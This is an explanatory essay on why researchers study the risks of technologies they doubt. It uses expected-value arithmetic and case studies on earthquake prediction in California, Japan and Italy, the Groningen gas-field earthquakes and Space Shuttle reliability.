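# Studying a technology's risks while doubting the technology

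## What it means to doubt a technology and study its risks

A risk researcher studies how a technology or a natural process could cause harm, and how to reduce that harm. Some work for the technology's developer, meaning the company, agency or laboratory that builds or promotes it. Others work for universities, regulators or campaign groups. Many risk researchers broadly accept the developer's account of what the technology will do, but some think it will disappoint, come decades late or fail more often than the developer admits, or think nobody should build it.

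If a researcher expects a machine not to work, studying the dangers it would pose if it did work seems like a waste of time. An outsider might even suspect that the researcher secretly believes the promises made about it.

Ordinary safety work gives a reason not to rush to that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. It is better to delay the flight and find the engine in good order than to take off and discover that it isn't. The inspector doesn't have to believe in the defect before checking for it. But an inspection is a small burden compared with a crash, and not every precaution against a doubtful technology is so small. How far the comparison holds depends on what exactly the researcher doubts and on a calculation of whether the risk justifies the precaution.

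### Four kinds of doubt

Doubt about performance is doubt that a technology will do what its developers say it will do. For example, a householder may not believe that a home battery will run the heating through the night. Doubt about timing is doubt about when the technology will arrive, as when a commuter expects a new railway line to open, but not in the advertised year. Doubt about safety is doubt about the developers' estimate of how likely the technology is to fail or cause harm. A rider has this doubt if he thinks an electric scooter's brakes fail more often than the manufacturer claims. Someone who doubts a technology's worth may accept that it works and still not want it, as when a person grants that the doorbell cameras on a street work perfectly but thinks the street would be better without them.

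A person can easily have one of these doubts without the others. The critic of doorbell cameras accepts that they work and, if anything, objects because they do. The commuter may be longing for the railway. Air bags show the difference between doubting a technology's safety and doubting its performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many builds, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. Inflated air bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor, and engineers reduced the number only by studying real accidents. A person could have been confident in 1990 that air bags would inflate in a crash and still have been right to doubt that the tests had found every way the bags could hurt someone.

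Someone who thinks a technology is more dangerous than its developers say, or not worth having, has an obvious reason to study its risks. Studying them seems to need explaining only when the person doubts that the technology will work, or that it will work soon.

Doubt is also different from caution. In the encyclopedia's terms, pessimism is believing that bad outcomes are more likely than the evidence best supports, while caution is choosing the option that makes the worst outcomes least likely, even if it does somewhat worse on average. A researcher can doubt a technology's prospects on good evidence, without being a pessimist, and still be very cautious about the small chance of being wrong. Someone who doubts that a technology will work is also more hopeful than others about avoiding disasters that require it to work, because they think those disasters are unlikely.

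### Hazard, risk and mitigation

A hazard is something that could cause harm. UNDRR's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, covers processes, natural phenomena and human activities, and counts economic disruption and environmental damage as harm along with death and injury. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be. INEE's *Hazard*, from a network of agencies that work on education in emergencies, gives the example of a small earthquake that strikes an empty desert once in a hundred years. The earthquake is a hazard but poses very little risk to people, while a flood that puts three metres of water into a city every five to ten years poses a much greater risk.

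Engineers and economists often express risk as a single number, the probability of an event multiplied by a measure of its severity, such as the number of deaths. The *Reactor Safety Study*, an influential American report of 1975 on nuclear power, brought that usage into risk analysis, and it is now the standard technical one in many fields. Disaster planners commonly use a second formula, which PreventionWeb's *Hazard* gives as hazard multiplied by exposure (who and what is in the way) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer). Under this formula, people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard, for example by moving out of the flood plain or building on stilts.

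Mitigation, in the broad sense that suits technologies, is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. UNDRR's *Mitigation* uses the word more narrowly, for lessening the impact of a hazardous event, and notes that in climate policy it means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Safety engineers distinguish between removing a hazard, for example by replacing a flammable material with one that does not burn, and keeping the material but installing fire extinguishers. They generally prefer removal, because an unforeseen chain of events can always start a fire while there is something to burn. For a new technology, removal means not building it, and a person who sees little benefit in the technology will think much less is lost by that than its developers do.

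### Developers' forecasts as a source of evidence

To estimate a technology's risks, a researcher needs a forecast of what it will do and when. The developer knows the technology best and usually has a forecast ready. The sociology of expectations, a line of research that grew up in the 1990s and 2000s, gives reasons to treat that forecast with care. Researchers in this field study the effects predictions have at the time people make them. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it.

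Predictions about a new technology serve largely to bring in money and support. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, observed that new fields need high expectations to raise their profile and attract allies, but that disappointment is likely because early forecasts tend to play down the organisational and cultural factors on which a technology's future may depend. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, went further, arguing that developers almost have to exaggerate because a modest promise would not attract enough interest to start the work. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, described the usual sequence. Somebody makes a vague promise about a possible world, funders and engineers turn it into a list of more specific functions, and the list becomes a funded project with some protection from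 outside pressure. After several rounds, the gap between promise and product may or may not have narrowed, and sometimes the expectations collapse suddenly. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to essays by the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

Xenotransplantation, transplanting animal organs and tissues into people, went through such a collapse. In the early 1990s, one of the leading British companies expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. In a later interview with Brown and Michael, a government regulator remembered thinking that researchers only had to get past hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on the foreign organ, and the rest would be easy. But researchers then found other immune barriers. According to Brown, the drug company Novartis eventually withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight.

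The interviews also bear on whom a risk researcher should ask. Brown and Michael use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, low among those who merely use it, and high again among outsiders who oppose the whole enterprise. So the scientist at the bench may be less sure than the investor or the patient. But the same scientist often has to raise funds, and sounds much surer while doing it. The interviews were few, and people looking back on a failure may remember the early optimism as more foolish than it was. Still, they suggest that a risk researcher does better to ask developers what went wrong last month than to read their announcements.

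None of this shows that developers' forecasts are false. A forecast that helps raise money can also be correct, and the money can help make it correct. Brown and Michael point out that sceptics also affect a new field's prospects, since saying "we have heard this before" makes it harder for the field to find allies. Hype distorts a technology's dangers as well as its benefits. In Brown's account the two inflate each other, since a technology that could do anything good could presumably do anything bad. A risk researcher can therefore predict harm where the developer predicts benefit and still rely on the developer's picture of a nearly all-powerful machine.

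### The arithmetic

Suppose a measure would reduce the harm from some promised technology. Let *p* be the chance that the technology arrives as promised, *q* the chance that it causes a disaster if it does arrive, *H* the size of that disaster, and *r* the share of the harm that the measure prevents. On average the measure is worth

*p* × *q* × *r* × *H*.

If, for example, *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.5 and *H* = £1,000 million, the measure is worth *p* × 0.1 × 0.5 × £1,000 million, or *p* × £50 million. A believer who puts *p* at 0.9 values it at £45 million, and a doubter who puts *p* at 0.05 values it at £2.5 million. Both should want the measure if it costs £1 million, but only the believer should want it at £10 million. Anyone who gives the technology more than a 2 per cent chance should be willing to pay £1 million, and anyone who gives it more than 20 per cent should be willing to pay £10 million.

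Each kind of doubt changes this sum differently. Doubt about performance lowers *p*. Doubt about timing lowers *p* for the next few years but may leave it high for later ones, so it mainly affects when to pay. Doubt about safety raises *q*, which can offset the other doubts. For example, a person who puts *p* at only 0.3 but thinks disaster is three times as likely as the believer does (*q* = 0.3) also gets 45.

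Doubters still have risks to worry about, because technologies that fall short also do harm if people rely on them anyway. Misplaced trust is reliance on a technology for something it cannot do dependably. The *Titanic* is the standard example. Engineers learned from its sinking that building a better ship helps little if it leads people to neglect the later line of defence, in that case the lifeboats. People can even start relying on a technology before there is a product. Brown describes how Iceland's government backed deCODE, a company that was to turn the population's genetic records into new drugs, and pressed for ordinary Icelanders to be able to buy its shares on an unregulated market. Many invested large sums, and after the company's stock market listing the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

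To count this kind of harm, let *f* be the chance that people rely on the technology and come to grief when it falls short, and *L* the size of the resulting loss. The expected harm is

(1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

With *f* = 0.2 and *L* = 100 it is 2 for the believer and 19 for the doubter. The first formula gave the value of a measure and this one gives the harm itself, so a fair comparison needs both on the same footing:

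| | Believer (*p* = 0.9) | Doubter (*p* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if the technology works | 90 | 5 |
| Expected harm from misplaced trust | 2 | 19 |
| Worth of halving the first harm only | 45 | 2.5 |
| Worth of halving the second harm only | 1 | 9.5 |
| Worth of halving both | 46 | 12 |

The two people now disagree about which danger is the main one. The ranking flips at *p* = 1/6, and anyone who puts *p* lower than that should worry more about people trusting the technology than about its working. Yet both people have something to study, and a measure that halved both harms would be worth 10 to either of them, though for nearly opposite reasons. Even someone certain that the technology would never arrive (*p* = 0) would face an expected harm of 20 from misplaced trust.

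Belief therefore affects which risks look largest and how much one would pay to reduce them, but one can study the risks without believing in the technology. Research can also change a doubter's mind about a measure without reducing the doubt. If researchers found that the disaster would be ten times as large as assumed, the measure worth 2.5 would be worth 25, and the doubter would pay 10 for it while still thinking the technology unlikely to succeed.

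### What the sum leaves out

The example holds *q*, *H* and *f* fixed and lets people differ only over *p*, but in practice they disagree about all four. Engineers know the failure rate of a component fairly well when it has a long record of use. For a new type of component they have experts' estimates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a different and much less reliable kind of number. A technology that does not exist yet has no record at all. Even when a machine has flown many times, its own engineers and managers can disagree widely about *q*, as they did with the Space Shuttle.

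Multiplying and adding also implies an attitude to large disasters that many people reject. A one-in-1,000 chance of one death comes to 0.001 expected deaths, and a one-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths comes to 0.0005. Anyone who goes by these averages must prefer the second risk, but plenty of thoughtful people would rather avoid the possibility of fifty deaths at once. A doubter who feels that way may reasonably pay more than 2.5.

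The sum contains no benefits, so doubt about a technology's worth does not affect it. Doubt about whether the technology will arrive does affect it, and matters most when a measure would do harm if the technology never came. A city might, for example, fence off its pavements to protect pedestrians from driverless cars. If the cars never come, the fences are a daily nuisance to pedestrians, counted here as a loss of 5. The believer still values the fences at 45 − (0.1 × 5) = 44.5. The doubter values them at 2.5 − (0.95 × 5), or about −2.3, and should oppose them even if they cost nothing to put up.

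The doubter can also favor a precaution that the believer opposes. A public warning not to rely on the cars would halve the harm from misplaced trust, which is worth 9.5 to the doubter. But if the cars do work, the warning keeps people out of a useful vehicle, at a loss of, say, 20. Weighing both outcomes by their own odds, the doubter expects a net gain of 8.5 from the warning and the believer expects a net loss of 17. More money would not settle either dispute, because each side expects the other's precaution to make things worse.

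## Earthquakes: doubting prediction, preparing anyway

Many seismologists think nobody can predict earthquakes, and many of them spend their careers reducing the damage earthquakes do. The technology they doubt is prediction, a system of instruments and expert judgement that would give people time to get out before the ground shook. Some governments have paid for such systems, and Japan wrote one into law.

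### Prediction and hazard estimates

Predicting an earthquake means specifying its time, place and magnitude within stated limits. Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) added in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* that predictions worth acting on would need narrow limits, few false alarms and few misses. Saying that a magnitude 7 earthquake will strike within 30 kilometres of a named city in the next three days would count as a prediction, but saying that California will have an earthquake this year would not, because that is bound to come true.

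Seismologists use "seismic hazard" to mean the chance of shaking of a given strength at a given place over several decades, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "hazard". To calculate it, they list the faults that could shake the site, estimate how often each produces earthquakes of each size and how strongly those earthquakes would shake the ground there, and add up the chances. Under many building codes, engineers must design for shaking so strong that there is only a 10 per cent chance of anything stronger in 50 years. This is about a 1 in 475 chance each year, because 1 − (474/475)⁵⁰ is about 0.10.

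An engineer can strengthen a hospital to that standard without knowing when the next earthquake will happen, but a mayor would need to know that to decide whether to evacuate the hospital on a given day.

### The Parkfield experiment

Parkfield is a small town on the San Andreas Fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 21.8 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey (USGS) forecast the next one for about 1988, 22 years after the last, and almost certainly before 1993. *Comparison with the forecast*, by CISN, a network of Californian earthquake agencies, traces their reasoning to the fairly regular timing of the earlier earthquakes. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had also looked alike, each coming 17 minutes after a magnitude 5 foreshock. The forecasters inferred that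 this stretch of fault broke in much the same way each time, an idea known as the characteristic earthquake model.

The evidence for regularity was five gaps between earthquakes, of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as having come a decade early, which made the rest of the series look more regular than it was.

Scientists then packed the area with seismometers, strainmeters in boreholes, creepmeters across the fault, magnetometers and lasers that measured tiny changes in distance. They wanted many kinds of instrument in one place so they could check an odd signal on one against the others, and years of records from quiet periods so they could recognize an odd signal. They also agreed on alert thresholds with California's emergency office. In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 shock crossed the highest threshold, and officials warned of a better than one-in-three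 chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours, but none occurred in that time.

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004 without a foreshock, and none of the instruments had picked up a usable warning sign. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable and that seismologists should improve models of where damaging shaking will occur and how strong it will be. Bakun, who had co-written the forecast 20 years earlier, now recommended much the same research as the people who had doubted it.

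Researchers still disagree about how badly the forecast failed. It got the place and size right but the date wrong by more than a decade. Jackson and Kagan, two of Geller's 1997 co-authors, argued in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the forecast was too vague to count as a prediction, since a chance earthquake could easily have matched it. They also objected that modellers kept adding adjustable parameters to the characteristic earthquake model after it had failed its tests, which made it harder to refute. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* presents the project as a success because the instruments were in place to record the earthquake in great detail. These views are compatible, since the instruments were worth having even without the hoped-for warning, and a sceptic could have supported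 installing them for that reason.

Parkfield was about as favourable a test of prediction as anyone could arrange, though one magnitude 6 earthquake can't show that larger ones have no precursors. According to USGS's *Predicting an Earthquake*, Parkfield was the agency's only remaining prediction research by October 2004. The rest of its effort in this area went into long-range probabilities for cities.

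### The 1997 argument and the replies to it

Seven years before the Parkfield earthquake, Geller and colleagues had set out a general case against prediction, based partly on physics. An earthquake begins as a small slip on a fault, and whether it stops there or grows depends on countless details of stress and rock strength across a large volume of the Earth's crust, most of which instruments can't reach. They thought the crust was in a state of "self-organised criticality", meaning it is always close enough to failure for any small earthquake to cascade into a large one. As evidence, they pointed out that the numbers of small and large earthquakes follow the same simple mathematical curve over a huge range of sizes, as in other self-organised critical systems. If large earthquakes begin exactly as small ones do, there may be no distinctive signal to detect beforehand.

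They also reviewed the search for precursors, the warning signs that a predictor would need. Researchers had reported thousands, from changes in well water to the behaviour of animals, but nearly always after the earthquake. A group of prediction researchers had set standards for a credible precursor and invited nominations. None of the 31 nominations fully met the standards.

The most famous successful prediction was doubtful too. Chinese seismologists said they had predicted the Haicheng earthquake of February 1975 and that very few people had died. But an official publication from 1988 put the death toll at 1,328. Residents had also felt small shocks starting more than a day before the earthquake, so some may have left their houses because of the shocks rather than the prediction. In 1976, an earthquake that nobody had predicted killed at least 240,000 people at Tangshan.

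Geller and colleagues didn't claim to have proved prediction impossible, but they said it made no practical difference whether it was impossible or just extremely hard, because each failed attempt makes the next less likely to succeed. How much less likely depends on the chance that the failed attempt would have found a usable precursor if one existed. Suppose someone starts by giving a 50 per cent chance that such a precursor exists, and each decade of searching would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it if it did. After ten decades of failure, the chance that it exists is about 3 per cent. If each decade's search had only a 5 per cent chance, because the instruments were crude and large earthquakes rare, the chance that it exists is still about 37 per cent.

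The replies in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (*Science*, 1997) were partly about that question. Richard Aceves and Stephen Park argued that geophysical methods were only a few decades old, so a century of failure was weak evidence about whether they could work. Each experiment also had to wait for an earthquake, and they thought their own colleagues had been too quick both to promise results and to give up. Max Wyss argued from physical evidence. Between 10 and 30 per cent of large earthquakes have foreshocks days to months before, which suggests a preparatory process that instruments might detect. Measurements in Hawaii, California and Japan also showed strain building up before large earthquakes and dropping afterwards, which it shouldn't do if every part of the crust were always about to fail.

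Geller and his co-authors answered that a foreshock can only be recognised as one after the main shock. They compared foreshocks to speeding, which often precedes a car crash, though very few speeding drivers crash. This seems to me the weak point in Wyss's case as a defence of short-term alarms, because a sign that usually isn't followed by a large earthquake can't justify evacuating a city.

*Rethinking earthquake prediction*, by Lynn Sykes and two colleagues, made a stronger reply by disputing the definition. It accepts that the whole globe or a continent may be in a state of self-organised criticality, but not the area around a fault that has just broken in a large earthquake, where the stress has dropped. It also rejects the idea that only very accurate predictions are useful, since people can respond to different kinds of forecast with different measures. This is a good argument for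 forecasts over years and decades but a much weaker one for a three-day alarm, and later evidence from Parkfield went against those who hoped for one.

The two camps were closer on what to do in the meantime. Geller's group wanted money for hazard estimates, earthquake-resistant design, tsunami warnings and quickly locating earthquakes so that help could reach the right place. Aceves and Park, who wanted prediction research to continue, agreed in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* that reducing earthquake damage was more valuable in the near term.

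### Japan's Tokai programme

Japan began a national prediction programme in the 1960s. In 1969 the seismologist Kiyoo Mogi pointed out that the Tokai region, on the coast between Tokyo and Nagoya, had not had a great earthquake since 1854, although neighbouring stretches of the plate boundary had broken in 1944 and 1946. In 1976 Katsuhiko Ishibashi, then a research associate at the University of Tokyo, said that it wouldn't be strange if a Tokai earthquake struck within several years. *Major quakes force self-reflection on direction of research* credits his warning with leading to the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act of 1978.

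The Act was based on the assumption that detectable signs would precede the earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) monitored strainmeters around the clock for "pre-slip", a slow sliding deep on the fault before the sudden break. The main evidence for pre-slip was a set of old-fashioned survey measurements from around the time of the 1944 earthquake. If the instruments showed something abnormal, a committee of experts would judge whether an earthquake was imminent, the head of the agency would tell the prime minister, and the cabinet would decide whether to issue a warning.

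A warning would have stopped the bullet trains and closed the motorways, banks, department stores and schools. In *Two grave issues concerning the expected Tokai Earthquake*, Mogi (2004) compared this to martial law and doubted the country could keep it up for more than a few days.

Mogi is hard to class as a believer in prediction or a doubter. He had raised the alarm about Tokai, he thought precursors worth looking for, and from 1991 he chaired the committee that would have had to recognise them. But he expected any real signs to be faint and confusing. He argued that if officials could only issue a full warning or none, they would either shut down the region unnecessarily or hesitate until it was too late. He wanted an intermediate "grey" warning under which trains would slow down, hospitals and banks would stay open, and people would secure their furniture and turn off the gas. The government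 made no move towards one, and he resigned in 1996. He also thought it dangerous to run the Hamaoka nuclear power station near the centre of the expected earthquake.

Geller, who worked in Tokyo, attacked the programme from outside. A month after the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, which struck a different part of the coast, AFP's *Japan's seismologists blinded to March 11 quake* (2011) reported his call to scrap the Tokai system and repeal the law. He argued that all of Japan was at risk and that every earthquake since 1979 to kill ten or more people had struck an area the official maps rated as relatively unlikely to have one. That count is evidence against the maps but doesn't prove them wrong, because lower-rated areas cover most of the country and would together produce some deadly earthquakes even if the maps were right.

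His worry about public belief had some support. In a government poll of September 1995, which Geller and colleagues cite, about 35 per cent of respondents thought the Tokai earthquake could be predicted. Anyone who put off bolting a bookcase to the wall until a warning came would have misplaced their trust.

The alarm had never gone off by 2017, when a government committee concluded that nobody could predict the time, place and size of such an earthquake with high certainty. *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake* (Kamaya, 2019) describes how the JMA then stopped issuing its Tokai information and began a broader service in November of that year. *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough* (Ohtani and Tanihara, 2023) calls this a move from "deterministic" to "uncertain" information, which is close to what Mogi had asked for 30 years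 earlier.

### Nankai Trough advisories and probabilities

The new service covers the whole Nankai Trough, the undersea plate boundary that runs from Tokai to the southern island of Kyushu. It relies mostly on the tendency of one large earthquake to make another nearby more likely. The Cabinet Office's *Preparedness for Nankai Trough Major Earthquakes* reports that, of 103 earthquakes of about magnitude 8 around the world, seven were followed within a week by another of similar size nearby. A first shock of magnitude 8 therefore raises the chance of a great Nankai earthquake from about 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary week to about 1 in 15. The government then asks people who could not escape a tsunami in time to evacuate for a week. After a magnitude 7 shock the chance is only about one in a few hundred, and the government asks people to check their supplies and escape routes.

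The one-week period is a compromise between the risk of a second earthquake and how long people will tolerate the disruption. In 1854 the second great earthquake followed the first by about 32 hours, but in the 1940s the gap was two years. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Monitoring of Nankai Trough Heightened but No Abnormal Changes Observed* (2024) quotes Nobuo Fukuwa, one of the system's designers, on the harm that a longer evacuation could do to people's health and daily lives.

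The JMA issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. It covered 707 municipalities and ended a week later without a larger shock. A Kyodo news agency report carried by Bernama said that local authorities had stepped up their preparations and that some tourism businesses had lost trade in the holiday season. In December 2025 the JMA used a similar system for northern Japan for the first time. According to *Earthquake Advisory* (2025), the chance of a large earthquake there had risen from 0.1 to 1 per cent for the week, and nobody had to evacuate in advance or close a school. At 1 per cent, about 99 advisories in 100 will not be followed by a large earthquake, so the system only makes sense if each advisory causes little disruption.

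In January 2025 the Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee put the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 Nankai earthquake within 30 years at about 80 per cent. In September it replaced that figure with two, "60 to 90 per cent or higher" and "20 to 50 per cent". *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), explains that the higher range uses records of how far past earthquakes lifted the ground at one harbour, Murotsu, on the theory that a smaller slip means a shorter wait for the next earthquake. Those records cover only three earthquakes and contain errors. The lower range uses only the timing of past earthquakes, which is the committee's method for other parts of Japan.

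The committee said there was not yet a scientific basis for choosing between the methods, but it recommended stressing the higher range on the principle of acting when in doubt. Yonhap's *日, 홋카이도 동부 해역 30년내 강진 확률 90%로 올려* (2026) reported that the committee kept both methods in January 2026. The mayor of Shizuoka, in the old Tokai warning area, complained in Tokyo Weekender and to the government that residents would find the gap between the two ranges extremely confusing.

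The gap between the estimates matters less than it looks for most practical purposes. The government plans to cut the worst-case death toll of 298,000 by 80 per cent within ten years, mainly through tsunami shelters, stronger buildings and evacuation drills. These measures would be worth having whether the chance of an earthquake is 30 per cent or 80 per cent.

### Measures that need no prediction

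The government expects tsunamis alone to kill more than 200,000 people in the worst case, a late-night earthquake in winter. *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes* gives the government's estimate that tsunami deaths would fall to around 90,000 if most people left quickly and warnings reached them. People would start leaving after the shaking, so nobody would have to predict the earthquake.

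Earthquake early warning systems detect earthquakes that have already begun rather than predicting them. The fastest seismic waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second and do little damage, while the destructive ones travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second and take nearly 30 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If instruments near the source detect the earthquake and computers send an alert within 10 seconds, people in the city have almost 20 seconds to stop trains and get under tables. People close to the source may get no warning.

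Early warning can fail too. TECH+'s *【更新】なぜ起きた?* (2026) reported that the JMA cancelled an alert on 16 October 2026 after overestimating the magnitude of an earthquake near the Kuril Islands as 9.9. But such a mistake interrupts people for minutes, while a mistaken Tokai warning could have closed a region for days.

Both camps can support building codes and early warning. Hazard maps are more contentious. In 1997 Geller and his co-authors recommended statistical estimates of earthquakes over 30 to 100 years, but Geller later rejected the official Japanese maps because he thought they relied on the same belief in regular cycles as the Tokai forecast. The Japan Times (2017) published an argument that the public should ignore the government's 30-year forecasts. Someone who accepts this argument will still want strong buildings, but everywhere, and will object to a map that makes Tokai look dangerous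 and other places safe.

It is harder to say what the spending on prediction displaced. The Tokai forecast probably drew attention away from other places. The Kobe earthquake of 1995, which killed more than 6,000 people, occurred on a fault for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction. Money spent watching Tokai could have strengthened houses in Kobe, though it might not have been used that way. Although the Tokai forecast was doubtful, it also brought in money for ordinary protection, including national subsidies for urgently needed facilities in the region. GovTech describes how Shizuoka, the prefecture at the centre of the forecast, set out to become the best prepared in Japan, though complacency was setting in after 44 years without the earthquake.

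### The L'Aquila trial

By the end of March 2009, people in L'Aquila, in central Italy, had been feeling small tremors for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March the national Civil Protection Department brought members of its expert commission on major risks to the city for a short meeting. The experts agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and thought a large one unlikely, though they didn't rule it out.

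Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and had agreed with a suggestion that people relax with a glass of wine. His reasoning was wrong, because small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one, and a cluster of them slightly raises the odds of one. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

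Prosecutors charged seven men with manslaughter and with causing injury through negligence. Besides De Bernardinis, they were Franco Barberi, Enzo Boschi, Gian Michele Calvi, Mauro Dolce, Claudio Eva and Giulio Selvaggi, scientists or engineers who had taken part in the meeting. Prosecutors argued that the men had assessed the risk superficially and given out incomplete and contradictory information, which had persuaded some victims to stay indoors after the tremors that night when they would otherwise have gone outside. News reports often said, wrongly, that the men were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake.

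In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. In November 2015 Italy's highest criminal court, which reviews rulings on points of law, upheld both the acquittals and the reduced sentence.

The experts had been right to doubt Giuliani's predictions. But nobody can predict that there won't be an earthquake either, and residents paid more attention to the reassurance than to the uncertainty.

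### Groningen, where the earthquakes had an operator

The Groningen gas field in the north of the Netherlands is one of the largest in the world. The Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, began production there in 1963. Extracting gas lowers the pressure in the sandstone about 3 kilometres down, so the rock compacts and the stress on old faults changes, which makes some of them slip. The geographer Meent van der Sluis blamed gas extraction for a tremor near Assen in 1986. NAM dismissed the idea, and an official study accepted the connection only in 1993.

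On 16 August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge, the strongest the Groningen gas field had produced. Few people in Japan would have remarked on an earthquake that size, but it mattered in Groningen because the earthquakes there are shallow, the soil is soft, and nobody had designed the local brick houses to withstand shaking. It led the Dutch regulator, the State Supervision of Mines, to re-examine the assumption that the field could not produce an earthquake above about magnitude 3.9. Its analysts found that earthquakes had become more frequent as production rose and that they could no longer rely on that ceiling. In January 2013 the regulator advised cutting production as quickly and as far as was realistically possible.

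The minister of economic affairs, Henk Kamp, ordered about a year of further studies before deciding on a cut, and NAM also wanted more research first. Meanwhile production rose from about 48 billion cubic metres in 2012 to about 54 billion in 2013, the most in decades. Uncertainty about how strong the earthquakes could become had led the regulator to favour producing less until it knew more, but Kamp treated the same uncertainty as a reason to wait for the studies.

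Kamp restricted production in 2014, most sharply around the village of Loppersum, and lower limits followed. After another damaging earthquake in January 2018, the government announced it would end extraction by 2030 and later brought the date forward. Regular production stopped on 1 October 2023, and a law closed the field permanently in April 2024.

A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Groningers before gas* (translated title), in February 2023. It found that the state and the oil companies had put revenue and security of supply first and structurally ignored the interests of the people of Groningen, and that the Netherlands owed the region a debt of honour. It put the income from the field at about €363 billion for the state and about €65 billion for Shell and ExxonMobil. It also criticised how few people outside the companies knew enough to challenge them.

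The critics accepted that the technology worked, since the gas had been flowing for half a century, but they doubted its safety. Their case differs from the others here because people were causing the earthquakes. Natural earthquakes have no developer for a seismologist to agree or disagree with. The promoters of prediction were offering a form of protection, and rejecting it did not change the hazard.

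At Groningen, closing valves could reduce the hazard itself. The regulator had an option that no one in Shizuoka has, but following its advice would cost the government and two oil companies money. The operator held much of the data and employed many of the experts, and anyone arguing about the largest possible earthquake was also arguing about how much gas to sell.

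## Crewed spaceflight: the Space Shuttle and Artemis II

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in such cold weather. When NASA officials objected to the advice, the company's managers overruled their engineers.

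The critics at Groningen wanted the operator to pump less gas, but the Thiokol engineers had built part of the Shuttle and wanted it to fly. The best-known critic of Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, had worked for NASA for 45 years and had flown in space himself. Both he and the engineers had doubts about safety, but they thought human spaceflight was worth doing.

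### Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's 1986 report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers gave the low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

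People disagreed just as widely about individual parts. For the main engines, NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' running time. In about 250,000 seconds of operation they had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, and only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission, not counting the known problems that engineers had not solved.

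Solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's boosters had a longer record. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed that many of these were early flights of new designs. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket and that special care could bring it a little below 1 in 100, but he did not think anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. NASA officials replied that the count covered uncrewed rockets, and that because the Shuttle carried people its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it should be.

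Feynman's main complaint was about how NASA reasoned from past success. O-rings had eroded on several earlier flights, and officials took the Shuttles' safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. On one flight, the erosion was a third of the ring's radius deep. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three".

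A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode at all. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but analysts had fitted it to past measurements without understanding the cause, and some of those measurements were twice what the model predicted.

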